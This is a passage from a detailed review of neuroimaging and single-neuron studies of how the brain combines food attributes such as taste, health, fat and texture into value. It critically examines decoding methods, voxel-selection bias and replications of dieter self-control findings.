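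All of these imaging results share a weakness, which comes from what a voxel measures. According to Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, a typical 3 mm voxel contains more than 100,000 neurons, and the scanner picks up roughly their average. Suppose that half the neurons in a vmPFC voxel respond only to the meaning of the word (m) and the other half only to its appearance (a), each in proportion to the behavioural weight:

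meaning neurons: 0.66·m; appearance neurons: 0.17·a

voxel average: ½(0.66·m) + ½(0.17·a) = ½(0.66·m + 0.17·a) = ½V

The voxel tracks overall value perfectly because the scanner averages the neurons' activity, even though no single neuron adds the attributes together. The voxel would still correlate with both attributes if the neurons responded in somewhat different proportions, as long as it contained some neurons of each kind.

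This mixture passes all three tests. When the participant does not know the word, the meaning neurons have nothing to respond to, so the voxel tracks appearance alone, as the vmPFC did. The T-shirt results therefore show that information about both attributes reaches the same small area, but not that any neuron there combines them. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The same limitation applies to studies of dieters in which vmPFC activity tracks both taste and health. The argument does not affect the behavioural weights, and it matters less for the two specialised regions, where the claim is that activity follows one attribute and not the other.

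Indifference curves are a harder test for a mixture, because the responses of the two groups of neurons have to balance at the person's own rate of exchange. A mixture can still pass, even when the curve bends. For example, if one group responds to the base-2 logarithm of the fatty amount and the other to the base-2 logarithm of the sugary amount, their responses to the same three milkshake bundles are 1 and 3 for 2 and 8 ml, 2 and 2 for 4 and 4 ml, and 3 and 1 for 8 and 2 ml, so the total is always 4. With a suitable constant added to each amount before taking the logarithm, this works for every inward-bending curve of the type that Seak and colleagues fitted. They also accept that groups of neurons, each tracking a single component, could represent the value of a bundle.

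The brain could still use such a mixture. Cells elsewhere that receive input from both groups could add their signals, in which case integration would occur immediately after this region rather than within it.

### Looking inside the average

When value is a weighted sum of attributes, we would expect the same average activity in a voxel whether its neurons add the attributes together or each encode only one, so no regression can separate the two cases. The predictions differ when attributes multiply. In *Computing Value from Quality and Quantity in Human Decision-Making*, de Berker, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019) scanned 25 people as they evaluated gift cards worth £1 to £20 from three shops. They defined a card's quality as how much more a person would bid for each extra pound on it. If a pound at a favourite shop is worth 90 pence to someone and a pound at a dull one is worth 30 pence,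 an extra £10 adds £9 of value at the first shop and £3 at the second. If separate neurons encoded quality and quantity, the extra £10 would add the same amount of activity for both shops.

Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which borders the vmPFC, rose with quality and with quantity, and rose more steeply with quantity for better shops. This counts against a simple mixture, but the threshold for each of the three effects was lenient. The blood-oxygen signal is also not perfectly proportional to neural activity, and a curve in that relationship could make a plain sum of quality and quantity look like an interaction.

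de Berker and colleagues also used repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less when something they are sensitive to occurs again. Suppose a £20 card worth 30 pence in the pound follows a £10 card worth 60 pence in the pound. Both are worth £6. Neurons that carry the total should respond less to the second card, because the total has repeated. Neurons that carry only quality or only quantity should respond afresh, because both have changed. In the cingulate cortex, activity was lower the closer a card's total value was to that of the card before it.

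This is better evidence for integration than a correlation with both attributes, but the regression had no separate terms for changes in quality and in quantity. Two cards of similar value also tend to be similar in other ways, so neurons that encode only one attribute could have contributed to the effect. Barron and colleagues caution more generally that a region can inherit suppression from another region that supplies its input, in which case the integration would have happened elsewhere.

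Recording from single neurons avoids the averaging. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019), Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz gave two monkeys choices between bundles of two juices and recorded from the OFC. One test paired each bundle with an empty option. Of the 325 neurons that responded during this test, 139 (43%) followed the animal's indifference curves. Their firing changed between curves but not significantly along a single curve, and it reflected the animal's preference even when the preferred bundle had less of one juice. The mixed-voxel argument does not apply to these cells, because each was sensitive to both juices at close to the animal's own rate of exchange.

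The same region also contained a distinct set of 144 neurons that each tracked the amount of only one juice. When the researchers pooled the responses of such cells, the combined signal followed the behavioural indifference curves almost as closely as the integrating neurons did. If a human OFC voxel contains the same mixture of cells as the monkey OFC, we cannot tell from the milkshake experiment how much of the voxel's signal came from each kind.

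Later work from the group adds a test that changes the weights but not the juices. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* reports that monkeys sated on one juice gave up less of the other to get more of it, and their indifference curves flattened. Neurons whose firing had increased across the original curves no longer showed that increase, so they were evidently not just encoding the amounts on the screen. However, neurons that track value do not necessarily drive the choice, and *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* presents single-neuron evidence that the OFC compares options one attribute at a time.

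## Decoding separate attributes from orbitofrontal activity

The T-shirt and milkshake experiments tested for value at one location at a time. Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017) instead used pattern decoding to look for information about the nutrients in food in orbitofrontal activity (*Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*).

### Training and testing a classifier

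A classifier is a rule that turns a pattern into a prediction. The linear kind that Suzuki and colleagues used, called a support vector machine, multiplies the activity of each voxel by a coefficient and adds up the results:

score = b + u1·x1 + u2·x2 + ...

Here x1 is the activity of the first voxel, u1 is its coefficient and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the prediction is "high", for example high in fat. Otherwise it is "low". These voxel coefficients are different from the weights that a person gives to attributes.

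Suppose a region has only two voxels. Fatty foods produce activity of 3 in the first and 1 in the second, and lean foods produce 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, so a comparison of average activity would find no difference. But with coefficients of 1 and −1, the score is 2 for fatty foods and −2 for lean ones, and every prediction is right.

Training means choosing the coefficients that best separate patterns whose labels are already known. Suzuki and colleagues split each participant's ratings at the median, labeling about half the foods high in fat and half low. Each of the four scanning runs had 28 foods, so training on three runs used at most 84 patterns, while the lateral OFC region contained 2,325 voxels. With so many more voxels than patterns, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training patterns perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on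 the fourth run, which was not used in training, is informative. The researchers left out each run in turn and averaged the four accuracies, which guessing would put at 50%.

### Nutrients in the lateral OFC

The 23 participants had not eaten for three hours. In the scanner they saw a picture of a food for three seconds and then bid $0, $1, $2 or $3 for it under the usual auction rules. There were 56 foods, including fruit, cheese, sandwiches and chocolate bars, and each appeared four times. The keys for the four bids changed from trial to trial, so the classifier could not use activity from planned finger movements to decode value. Participants learned only after the scan that they would also rate each food's fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamin, sugar and sodium content, so they had no reason to think about nutrients while bidding to please the experimenters.

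Including or excluding each of six nutrients gives 2^6 = 64 possible regression models. The researchers tested each model by predicting each food's bid from the data on the other 55. The best model used fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with the actual bids, and a version that predicted only whether a food's value was high or low was right 70% of the time. People's beliefs about nutrients predicted their bids better than the true contents did. In the main regression, calories predicted bids no better than chance.

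A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variance in bids unexplained, so the model omitted much of what made these foods attractive. The choice of these four nutrients is also not clear-cut, because other sets scored nearly as well. On the researchers' transformed scale, the best model scored 0.481, the same model with sodium added scored 0.478, and the model without carbohydrate scored 0.465.

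Overall value was decodable from both the medial and the lateral OFC (P < 0.001 for each). All four nutrients were decodable from the lateral OFC, but none were from the medial OFC. The table gives the P value for each test, which is the probability of an average accuracy at least as high as the one observed if the patterns contained no information about the nutrient.

| Nutrient | Medial OFC | Lateral OFC | Lateral, value removed | Lateral, new foods | Lateral, reduced to medial size |
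|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Carbohydrate | 0.952 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| Protein | 0.230 | 0.015 | <0.001 | 0.087 | 0.008 |
| Vitamins | 0.508 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.011 |

The paper plots the accuracies, but the test statistics indicate how large the effects were. For each nutrient, the average accuracy in the lateral OFC was only about half a standard deviation above 50%. If accuracies followed a bell curve, those for any one nutrient would be below 50% in around three in ten people. For value, the average was about one standard deviation above 50% in the lateral OFC and 0.7 in the medial OFC.

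Suzuki and colleagues then used a psychophysiological interaction analysis, as Lim and colleagues had done with T-shirts, to look for where the brain might combine the nutrients. While participants looked at a food, the value-coding part of the medial OFC became more strongly coupled with all four lateral sites where a nutrient was most decodable. The P values ranged from 0.048 for fat to below 0.001 for protein. The value-coding part of the lateral OFC showed this increase only for carbohydrate and vitamins. The researchers conclude that the lateral OFC represents the nutrients and the medial OFC integrates them into a value.

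The coupling fits that account but supports it only weakly. As with the T-shirts, the direction of influence is unknown, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the coupling was stronger for the medial value area than for the lateral one. One of the four nutrient locations is also uncertain. The researchers found them by running the classifier on a small sphere of voxels centred on each point in turn, and the best location for vitamins did not quite reach significance (P = 0.080).

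### What the controls rule out

If people bid more for fatty foods, a classifier for fat could succeed by detecting value. To test this, Suzuki and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of value from both the nutrient ratings and the brain responses. Three nutrients could still be decoded, but the decoding of fat was no longer significant.

The classifiers could also have learned to recognise individual foods. Runs 1 and 3 showed the same 28 foods, and runs 2 and 4 showed the other 28, so in the main analysis every test food had also appeared in the training data. When the researchers trained the classifier on one set of foods and tested it on the other, they could still decode fat, carbohydrate and vitamins, but protein fell just short.

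Another possibility is that all four classifiers picked up the same pattern, such as a general difference between snacks and fresh food. If so, a classifier trained on one nutrient should also work for another. For five of the six pairs of nutrients, it did no better or worse than chance. For fat and vitamins, it did significantly worse than chance (P = 0.004) because participants tended to rate fatty foods as low in vitamins (average correlation −0.44). A classifier that responds to fat will tend to label fruit "low", which is the wrong answer for vitamins.

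The lateral OFC might therefore contain a single pattern that runs from fatty to vitamin-rich. To test this, the researchers repeatedly selected subsets of 42 of the 56 foods in which the correlation was weaker. Classifiers trained and tested on the same nutrient still performed above chance (P = 0.048), and those trained on one nutrient and tested on the other were no longer significantly below chance (P = 0.28). This is only modest evidence for two separate patterns, because using fewer foods also makes a real effect harder to detect.

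Differences in the pictures are harder to rule out. The researchers measured eight simple features of each image, including brightness, contrast and levels of red, green and blue. None was significantly decodable from the OFC, although contrast and green came close in the lateral part (P = 0.058 and 0.057). All eight were decodable from the primary visual cortex, as expected, but so were all four nutrients, even though this area mainly responds to simple features such as edges. Fatty foods evidently look different from vitamin-rich ones, and a classifier can use that difference wherever it affects brain activity.

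None of these controls accounts for food categories. Eleven of the foods were fresh fruit or vegetables, and ten were meat, fish, eggs or dairy. A region that distinguished these groups without encoding any nutrient would probably still allow some decoding of vitamins and protein, even for foods the classifier was not trained on.

The lateral region was also more than four times as large as the medial one, which had 533 voxels. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis 100 times using connected groups of lateral voxels the size of the medial region. They could still decode all four nutrients, so size does not explain the difference between the regions. The regions' names can be misleading, though, because the "lateral" region included everything except a strip near the midline. The best locations for carbohydrate and vitamins were only 15 and 18 mm from the midline, and other researchers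 might assign them to the central or medial OFC.

### Why a failure to decode does not prove absence

Suzuki and colleagues write that the lateral OFC encodes the nutrients and the medial OFC does not. Their results do not establish the claim about the medial OFC. If that region carries a weighted sum of the nutrients, its activity must contain some information about each of them.

Suppose a classifier gets a food's value right 55% of the time, and that 60% of high-value foods are high in protein and 60% of low-value foods are low in it. Someone who predicts protein from the decoded value will be right if both steps are right or both are wrong:

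0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51

With 23 people, an accuracy of 51% is almost impossible to distinguish from guessing.

The medial OFC could contain separate neurons for each nutrient without the classifier detecting them. Decoding from fMRI works only if such neurons are spread unevenly across voxels. If both voxels in the earlier example had equal numbers of neurons that prefer fatty foods and neurons that prefer lean foods, every food would produce activity of 2 in both voxels, and no classifier could tell the foods apart. The paper also reports no direct comparison of the regions' decoding accuracies, and a significant result in only one region doesn't show that the regions differ.

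The task also affects what can be decoded. In *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of 96 foods to 25 women, who only had to report the colour of a small cross on top of each picture. The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether foods that are similar in some respect also produce similar patterns of activity. In visual areas, foods with similar ratings for calories or healthiness produced slightly more similar patterns, but the two ratings were too closely correlated for the analysis to separate them. In the OFC, the patterns did not match the ratings of calories, healthiness or palatability.

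Yet average activity in the OFC was higher for high-calorie foods than for low-calorie ones. Its activity patterns were also inconsistent from person to person, which left little for any model to explain. Marrazzo and colleagues warn against concluding that the OFC plays no part in valuing food. It may represent these attributes mainly when people are judging food, as they were in the bidding experiment. However, Londerée and Wagner, in *The orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously encodes food health and contains more distinct representations*, report that the OFC encodes healthiness spontaneously.

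### Amount, value and weight

Even when decoding succeeds, it can be unclear whether a region encodes the amount of an attribute in the food (a) or the value that this amount adds (w·a), both of which differ from the attribute's weight (w).

Suppose Ana and Ben both give a cake a fat score of 2. Ana likes fatty food and has a weight of 0.5, so the fat adds 1 to the cake's value. Ben avoids it and has a weight of −0.5, so the fat subtracts 1. A classifier that separates fatty foods from lean ones could be equally accurate for both, so we couldn't infer the size or sign of either person's weight from its accuracy.

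It would also not show whether the region encodes the amount of fat or the value of the fat. Ana gives fat the same weight in every food, so the foods with the most fat are also the ones to which fat adds the most value, and the labels "high" and "low" are the same for amount and value. Regressing out overall value, as Suzuki and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because what is left of w·a is w times what is left of a, so amount and value remain perfectly correlated.

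To tell whether a region encodes an attribute's amount or its value, researchers need to change the weight a person gives the attribute while keeping the food the same, or use an attribute that people like best at a medium level. For example, someone who takes one sugar in coffee may find none and two equally unappealing. A region that encodes the amount of sugar should respond differently to those two cups, while a region that encodes its value should respond the same way to both.

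Decoding accuracy depends on noise as well as on an attribute's weight, so it is not a reliable measure of weight. A region that encodes w·a will give a stronger signal when w is larger. Suppose fatty and lean foods shift the classifier's score by 0.5 in opposite directions, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy will be 69%. Doubling the weight raises it to 84%, but so does halving the noise, which could happen because a person lies more still in the scanner. The same problem affects experiments that test whether an attribute becomes easier to decode when people are told to think about it.

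Suzuki and colleagues could decode sugar from activity in the lateral OFC (P = 0.007), although the best model of participants' bids did not include it. They think that carbohydrate already accounted for sugar's effect. The evidence that a nutrient carried weight in participants' valuations had to come from their bids, because decoding it from the scans could not show this.

### Patterns before and after a meal

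A meal can change how much people want a food without changing the food. For *Coexistence of sensory qualities and value representations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, Yoshimoto, Okazaki and colleagues (2022) scanned 24 men while they rated the palatability of 128 pictured foods, once while hungry and once after lunch. The men repeated both sessions on a second day, one to six weeks later. The project was originally meant to test a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin, which had no detectable effect.

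The researchers compared the activity pattern for each food across sessions. In visual areas, the same food produced similar patterns whether or not the participant had eaten. In the lateral OFC, the patterns were similar only when both sessions took place before lunch or both took place after lunch. A hungry participant's pattern for a given dessert was recognisable weeks later if the participant was hungry again, but not about an hour later if the participant had since eaten.

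Value could explain this effect of the meal, because ratings fell after lunch and patterns in both the medial and the lateral OFC reflected palatability. Yoshimoto and colleagues therefore adjusted the comparison so that same-food and different-food pairs of patterns had the same spread of palatability differences. The effect remained (P = 0.015). They conclude that the lateral OFC represents both value and the sensory qualities a person expects from a food in their current state.

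The lateral OFC's patterns did not persist after lunch, although beliefs about a dessert's fat content presumably stayed the same, which suggests that the region does not encode only beliefs about nutrients. The classifiers in the bidding experiment may therefore have detected, at least in part, something closer to an attribute's current appeal than to its amount. But the "sensory qualities" interpretation was reached by ruling out alternatives, since participants rated only palatability. The hungry session also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the change.

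### The texture of fat

Studies that use pictures of food rely on what participants believe about it. In *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods*, Khorisantono, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead pumped seven different milkshakes into the mouths of 22 people in the scanner. Fat makes a liquid slippery, so they measured the friction between two pig tongues with each milkshake in between, which gave them a physical measure of this attribute that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. After tasting, participants bid for a larger serving.

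While the milkshake was in the mouth, activity patterns in the OFC, away from the midline, predicted both its friction and the participant's bid. Each could still be decoded after the researchers controlled for the other. A region that processes touch in the mouth carried information about texture but not about the bids. The researchers found no value signal in the vmPFC during tasting. A few seconds later, just before participants placed their bids, a value signal appeared in the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex and extended into the vmPFC.

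In the milkshake study, value was detectable in more lateral areas first. This does not fit easily with one of Suzuki and colleagues' suggestions, that the lateral OFC may receive its value signal from the medial OFC. But the vmPFC could have carried a value signal during tasting that the analysis did not detect.

The study also leaves uncertain which property of the milkshakes the OFC encoded. Friction and thickness had a correlation of −0.91, and neither could be decoded after the researchers removed the other. A separate analysis of average activity only narrowly favoured friction (P = 0.046). The correlation also makes the behavioural weights hard to trust. Thicker milkshakes attracted slightly higher bids, yet thickness received a large negative weight once friction and nutrients were in the regression. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same seven milkshakes, so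 the study had no equivalent of the test on new foods.

Twenty of the participants later ate a lunch of three curries that differed in fat content. Those whose OFC patterns had reflected texture more strongly ate more fat. Together with body mass index, the two texture measures explained 46% of the variance in fat eaten, or about 36% after adjusting for the use of three predictors with 20 people. Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking decoding with weight. However, the sample is very small, and people who pay more attention to texture might both have clearer patterns and eat differently.

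Huang and Grabenhorst (2025), in *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans*, review this work and conclude that the OFC plays a key role in translating texture into value. Both co-authored the original study, and the review adds no new scans, so it does not independently confirm the finding. They also describe the link as specific to fat, because the brain measures did not predict the total amount of food eaten. But that result was close to significance (P = 0.086) in a sample of 20 people, so it is weak evidence of no relationship.

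The review also covers experiments that do estimate what a nutrient is worth. Three monkeys chose between milkshakes in varying amounts, as in the juice experiments. For one monkey, a high-fat milkshake was worth about 1.5 times as much as the same amount of a milkshake low in both fat and sugar. A high-sugar milkshake with the same calories as the high-fat one was worth about 3.1 times as much. These figures came entirely from the monkeys' choices. Similarly, in the human experiment, only the bids could show how many more credits a smoother milkshake was worth to a participant, even though friction could be decoded from OFC activity.

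## Measuring how self-control changes the weights

Studies of self-control can help separate the amount of an attribute from its value, because the weight of health varies while the foods stay the same. Some studies compare people who give health different weights, and others ask the same person to choose with different goals in mind. If activity in the vmPFC follows a weighted sum of attributes, health should affect that activity more when it has a larger weight in people's choices.

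### Dieters who resist and dieters who give in

*Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009) is the best-known comparison between people. The researchers scanned people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods for taste and, in a separate block, for health. The researchers then picked a food that the participant had rated neutral on both, and the participant chose between it and each of the other foods. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", and the researchers used these answers to measure value. The researchers carried out one randomly selected choice.

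The researchers then sorted participants by their choices. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a later replication, describes the three criteria. Self-controllers had to refuse tasty but unhealthy foods, or accept healthy but unappealing ones, on more than half of the trials that offered such foods. Health also had to have a larger regression weight than taste, and health ratings alone had to explain the person's choices better than taste ratings alone. Nineteen people met all three criteria and 18 met none. The two groups were therefore extremes, and the difference in their behavioural weights resulted from how the researchers selected the groups.

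Activity in the vmPFC correlated with value across all participants. If that activity is simply proportional to value, with some constant k, then

activity = k·V = (k·w_taste)·taste + (k·w_health)·health

and a regression of activity on the two ratings should find an effect of health only in people whose choices give health some weight. Hare and colleagues found this pattern. In the self-controllers, vmPFC activity rose with both health (P < 0.001) and taste (P < 0.005). In the other group it rose with taste alone (P < 0.001). Across all 37 people, those whose choices depended more on health also had a larger effect of health in the vmPFC, with a slope of 0.85 (P < 0.001).

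A region that tracked only taste would have failed this test. But the result depends on which voxels the researchers tested.

### How the choice of voxels affects the result

For each participant, Hare and colleagues took the vmPFC voxel whose activity correlated most strongly with value and tested whether health affected activity in that voxel. The value ratings reflected health in one group but not in the other, so this procedure could by itself produce a difference between the groups.

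Suppose the vmPFC contained only noise. Over 50 choices, chance correlations between a voxel and value would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 20 independent voxels would reach about 0.27 on average. In a self-controller whose values have a correlation of 0.6 with health, that voxel's expected correlation with health would be 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.16, compared with zero in someone whose values are unrelated to health. With 19 people, the average of 0.16 would have a standard error of around 0.03 and would look like a strong effect. The slope across participants would appear too, because health would seem to affect the selected voxel more in people whose values depend more on health.

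The correlation with overall value appeared in a group analysis that did not depend on picking a voxel for each person, so the real vmPFC signal is not pure noise. Some of the health effect is therefore probably real, but its size is unknown.

Scholz and colleagues preregistered their replication and scanned 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met all three of the original criteria for self-control, so the researchers loosened the first criterion, which gave 15 self-controllers and 65 others. The self-controllers said yes to tasty but unhealthy foods 19% of the time, and the others 73%. The value signal in the vmPFC appeared again. Health had a significant effect there in the self-controllers (P = 0.046) and not in the others, but the difference between the groups was not significant (P = 0.093). The original paper had not reported this direct comparison. The slope linking behaviour to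 the vmPFC was 0.64 (P = 0.005).

When Scholz and colleagues averaged over the whole value-related part of the vmPFC instead of using each person's best voxel, the health effect in the self-controllers was no longer significant. They also found no significant effect of taste in this group, although the original study had found one. A sample of 15 could easily miss a real effect, so these results don't show that health is absent from the signal. Together, the two studies are good evidence that vmPFC activity tracks the value of food in dieters, but much weaker evidence about how much of that activity comes from health.

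### Lean and overweight people

Activity in the vmPFC may barely reflect health in people who are not committed dieters. Medic, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2016), in *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment*, gave a similar task to 23 lean and 40 overweight people, without requiring them to be on a diet. The choices were hypothetical because participants were going to eat a buffet lunch afterwards. Activity in the vmPFC rose with taste (P < 0.0001) but did not, on average, rise with health (P = 0.38), and the two groups did not differ detectably.

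This does not contradict the dieter study, because these participants also mostly ignored health when choosing. Judging by the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals, the average behavioural weights were about 0.56 for taste and 0.075 for health, and the corresponding effects in the vmPFC were about 0.38 and 0.04. Health therefore had about 13% of the weight of taste in behaviour and 11% in the brain. If the vmPFC signal is proportional to value, these ratios should match, because the constant k cancels out. But the interval for the health effect in the vmPFC ran from −0.04 to 0.12, so the brain data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about −10% to 30%. Medic and colleagues also used the voxel that best tracked value in each person, which pushes the two ratios together even if the voxel contains only noise.

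Individuals differed widely around these averages, and those with a stronger health effect in the vmPFC ate a larger share of healthy food at the buffet (P = 0.03). Together with weight group, this neural measure explained 22% of the variance in that share. Replacing it with the weight each participant gave to health when making choices in the scanner raised the figure to 35%. The researchers did not report testing whether the neural measure improved predictions based on those choices.

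Overweight participants also ate a smaller share of healthy food than lean participants whose choices gave health the same weight. Medic and colleagues suggest that the physical presence of food arouses a motivation that hypothetical choices do not capture. They accept that overweight participants may instead have given health less weight when the food was real. In either case, weights estimated in one setting may not hold in another.

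### Giving one person several goals

People who weight health differently also differ in other ways, including how tempting they find unhealthy food. Studying the same person under different goals avoids this problem.

In *Cognitive Regulation during Decision Making Shifts Behavioral Control*, Hutcherson, Plassmann and colleagues (2012) asked people to increase or reduce their cravings for foods while choosing. Activity in both the vmPFC and the dlPFC correlated with value. Attempts to reduce craving did not alter the value signal in the vmPFC, according to the summary in *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson, 2021). During these attempts, the dlPFC became less active overall, and its activity became more closely related to people's expressed preferences.

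This makes weights hard to locate in the brain, because a person's weights can change without any change in the regions that represent value. Suppose choices depend on b1 times a vmPFC signal plus b2 times a dlPFC signal, where the first signal mostly reflects taste and the second mostly reflects health. If b1 falls and b2 rises, the behavioural weights of taste and health will change even though neither signal has changed.

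Reducing a craving lowers the value of food in general, but the instructions in Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, targeted particular attributes. In the food task, 36 people chose between a neutral food and each of 90 others under three instructions: respond naturally, focus on health, or focus on taste. They chose the healthier option 44% of the time when responding naturally and 79% when focusing on health. Focusing on taste made little difference (42%), presumably because people were already choosing by taste.

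Tusche and Hutcherson estimated the weights with an evidence accumulation model, in which a weight is the amount one rating point adds to the running tally at each time step. Wilson and colleagues used ordinary regression in a similar experiment with 50 people. In *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022) fitted an accumulation model to three samples totalling 113 people, including the 36 from the 2018 study. The units differ between studies, so the weights in the table can be compared only within a row.

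| Study | Taste, natural | Taste, health focus | Health, natural | Health, health focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tusche and Hutcherson | 0.0163 | 0.0044 | −0.0003 | 0.0121 |
| Wilson and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable | 0.0058 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 | 0.0042 |

The change is large enough to reverse many choices. The cake from the earlier example is 1 point tastier than the apple and 4 points less healthy. With the natural weights in the first row, the tally moves towards the cake by 0.0163 × 1 + 0.0003 × 4 = 0.0175 per step. With the health-focus weights, it changes by 0.0044 × 1 − 0.0121 × 4 = −0.044 per step, so it moves towards the apple about two and a half times as fast, and the person chooses the apple.

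In all three rows, an instruction to think about health also reduced the weight of taste, by 40% to 73%. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that an instruction changes only one weight. Some participants may also have answered as they thought the researchers wanted. One choice per person could have real consequences, which discourages such answers, but Tusche and Hutcherson acknowledge they cannot rule them out.

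### Which regions changed

Tusche and Hutcherson then tested whether an attribute became easier to decode when its weight went up. They used support vector regression to predict each attribute's value on held-out scanning runs, and repeated this across the brain. The same participants had done an altruism task, on average 16 months earlier, in which they accepted or rejected ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The instructions in that task were to respond naturally, to focus on ethics, or to focus on the partner's feelings.

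| Attribute | Easier to decode during | Main regions where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| Healthiness | Health focus | Right lateral prefrontal cortex, including the dlPFC; visual cortex |
| Tastiness | Natural choice and taste focus | Right superior frontal gyrus, extending towards the dlPFC; left motor cortex; visual cortex |
| Own money | Natural choice | Upper medial prefrontal cortex; right middle frontal gyrus |
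| Partner's money | Partner focus, compared with ethics focus | Precuneus; right temporoparietal junction; visual cortex |
| Fairness | Ethics and partner focus | Left frontal cortex, near the middle of the cingulate |

The precuneus and the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, are active when people think about what others believe and feel. The effects for healthiness, tastiness and own money overlapped in one part of the right dlPFC.

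The motor cortex result shows why these changes need careful interpretation. Each participant pressed buttons with the right hand, which the left motor cortex controls, and each button kept the same meaning throughout. When people chose by taste, a food's taste largely determined which finger they moved, so taste would have been easier to decode from that region even if it held no information about food. The visual cortex results could similarly reflect where people looked or what they attended to.

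A test by Tusche and Hutcherson bears on whether the dlPFC encoded only the coming response. A classifier trained on taste in the shared dlPFC area could usually predict taste under other instructions, but not healthiness or own money. If the area encoded only the response, a classifier trained on taste during taste-driven choices should have worked for health during health-driven ones. They conclude that the dlPFC represents each attribute with a separate pattern, which is reasonable, although it relies partly on failures to decode.

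Patterns in the same area also predicted which participants would change their weights most. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.51 for taste and 0.42 for health. Patterns from the food task also predicted how far people had reduced the weight they gave their own money in the altruism task (r = 0.50). With only 36 participants, these correlations are imprecise, but the two tasks were more than a year apart, so the link between them is hard to attribute to a passing mood.

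In the vmPFC, by contrast, decoding accuracy did not change detectably with the instructions, even in extra analyses aimed at this region, although all five attributes and overall value could be decoded there. This fits poorly with the idea that the vmPFC carries the total with its current weights. If taste and health varied independently and by the same amount, the weights in the first row of the earlier table imply that health accounted for almost none of the variance in value during natural choice and 88% of it during health focus. A region that carried the total should therefore have shown a large change.

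One possible explanation is that the vmPFC represents attributes before the brain weights them. Tusche and Hutcherson mention that it may belong to an earlier stage of valuation. Another is that the healthiness signal in the vmPFC was too faint for the method to detect a change in it. Healthiness was decodable in a vmPFC cluster of six voxels, whereas the cluster for tastiness had 1,097 and extended well beyond the vmPFC.

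Wilson and colleagues obtained similar results with ordinary regression. In the area they labelled vmPFC, activity rose with taste regardless of the goal. In the right dlPFC, activity rose with health, and more steeply when participants focused on health. But the centre of the area labelled vmPFC is about 30 mm from the peak of the vmPFC value signal that Medic and colleagues reported, and Wilson and colleagues' own table lists it in area 24, part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The taste finding is therefore weak evidence for a fixed taste signal in the vmPFC itself.

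Their study also tested whether this area's influence on choices changed. Activity there predicted choices less well when people were trying to reduce their desire for food than when they chose naturally (P = 0.03), even after controlling for taste and health. When they focused on health, the drop was not quite significant (P = 0.08). This is consistent with goals changing how strongly a signal affects choices, as well as the signal itself.

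### The dispute over the dlPFC

Researchers disagree about what the dlPFC contributes to these changes. Hare and colleagues proposed that it adjusts the value signal in the vmPFC. In their study, self-controllers had more left dlPFC activity than the other dieters when resisting temptation, and both groups had more when they succeeded than when they failed. Self-controllers with more dlPFC activity also had weaker vmPFC responses to tasty but unhealthy foods (P < 0.05).

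In a connectivity analysis, Hare and colleagues found no direct coupling between the dlPFC and the vmPFC. But the dlPFC was negatively coupled with another part of the left frontal lobe, in area 46, which was positively coupled with the vmPFC. They suggest that the dlPFC acts through this intermediate area. However, two linked correlations are weak evidence for a pathway. If the first were −0.5 and the second 0.5, the correlation between the dlPFC and the vmPFC could be anything from −1 to 0.5.

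Scholz and colleagues could not confirm this part of the study. Their self-controllers did not have more dlPFC activity than the others, and average activity in the region did not differ between successes and failures. They did find a difference when they followed the original method and picked, for each person, the dlPFC voxel where successes most exceeded failures. But the same method also produced a difference in white matter, which is mainly nerve fibres and where no such difference would be expected. In the connectivity analysis, they did not find the indirect pathway among the 15 self-controllers, but they saw signs of it among the 59 people who had shown any self-control.

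The proposal has nevertheless been influential. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (2014) applied it to choices between less money now and more money later, and *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* (2024) still takes it as a starting point. The 2024 study located the dlPFC by finding where activity was higher on the harder trials of an interference task, so its choice of region cannot separate self-control from difficulty.

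A second view is that the dlPFC carries information about value itself. Hare and colleagues argued against this because dlPFC activity in their study did not correlate with health ratings, but the three later experiments on changing goals all found value information there. These results may concern different areas, since Hare and colleagues studied an area on the left, while the health effects in the 2018 and 2021 studies were on the right. Scholz and colleagues add that the area Hare and colleagues studied is probably part of the inferior frontal gyrus, which most researchers do not count as dlPFC.

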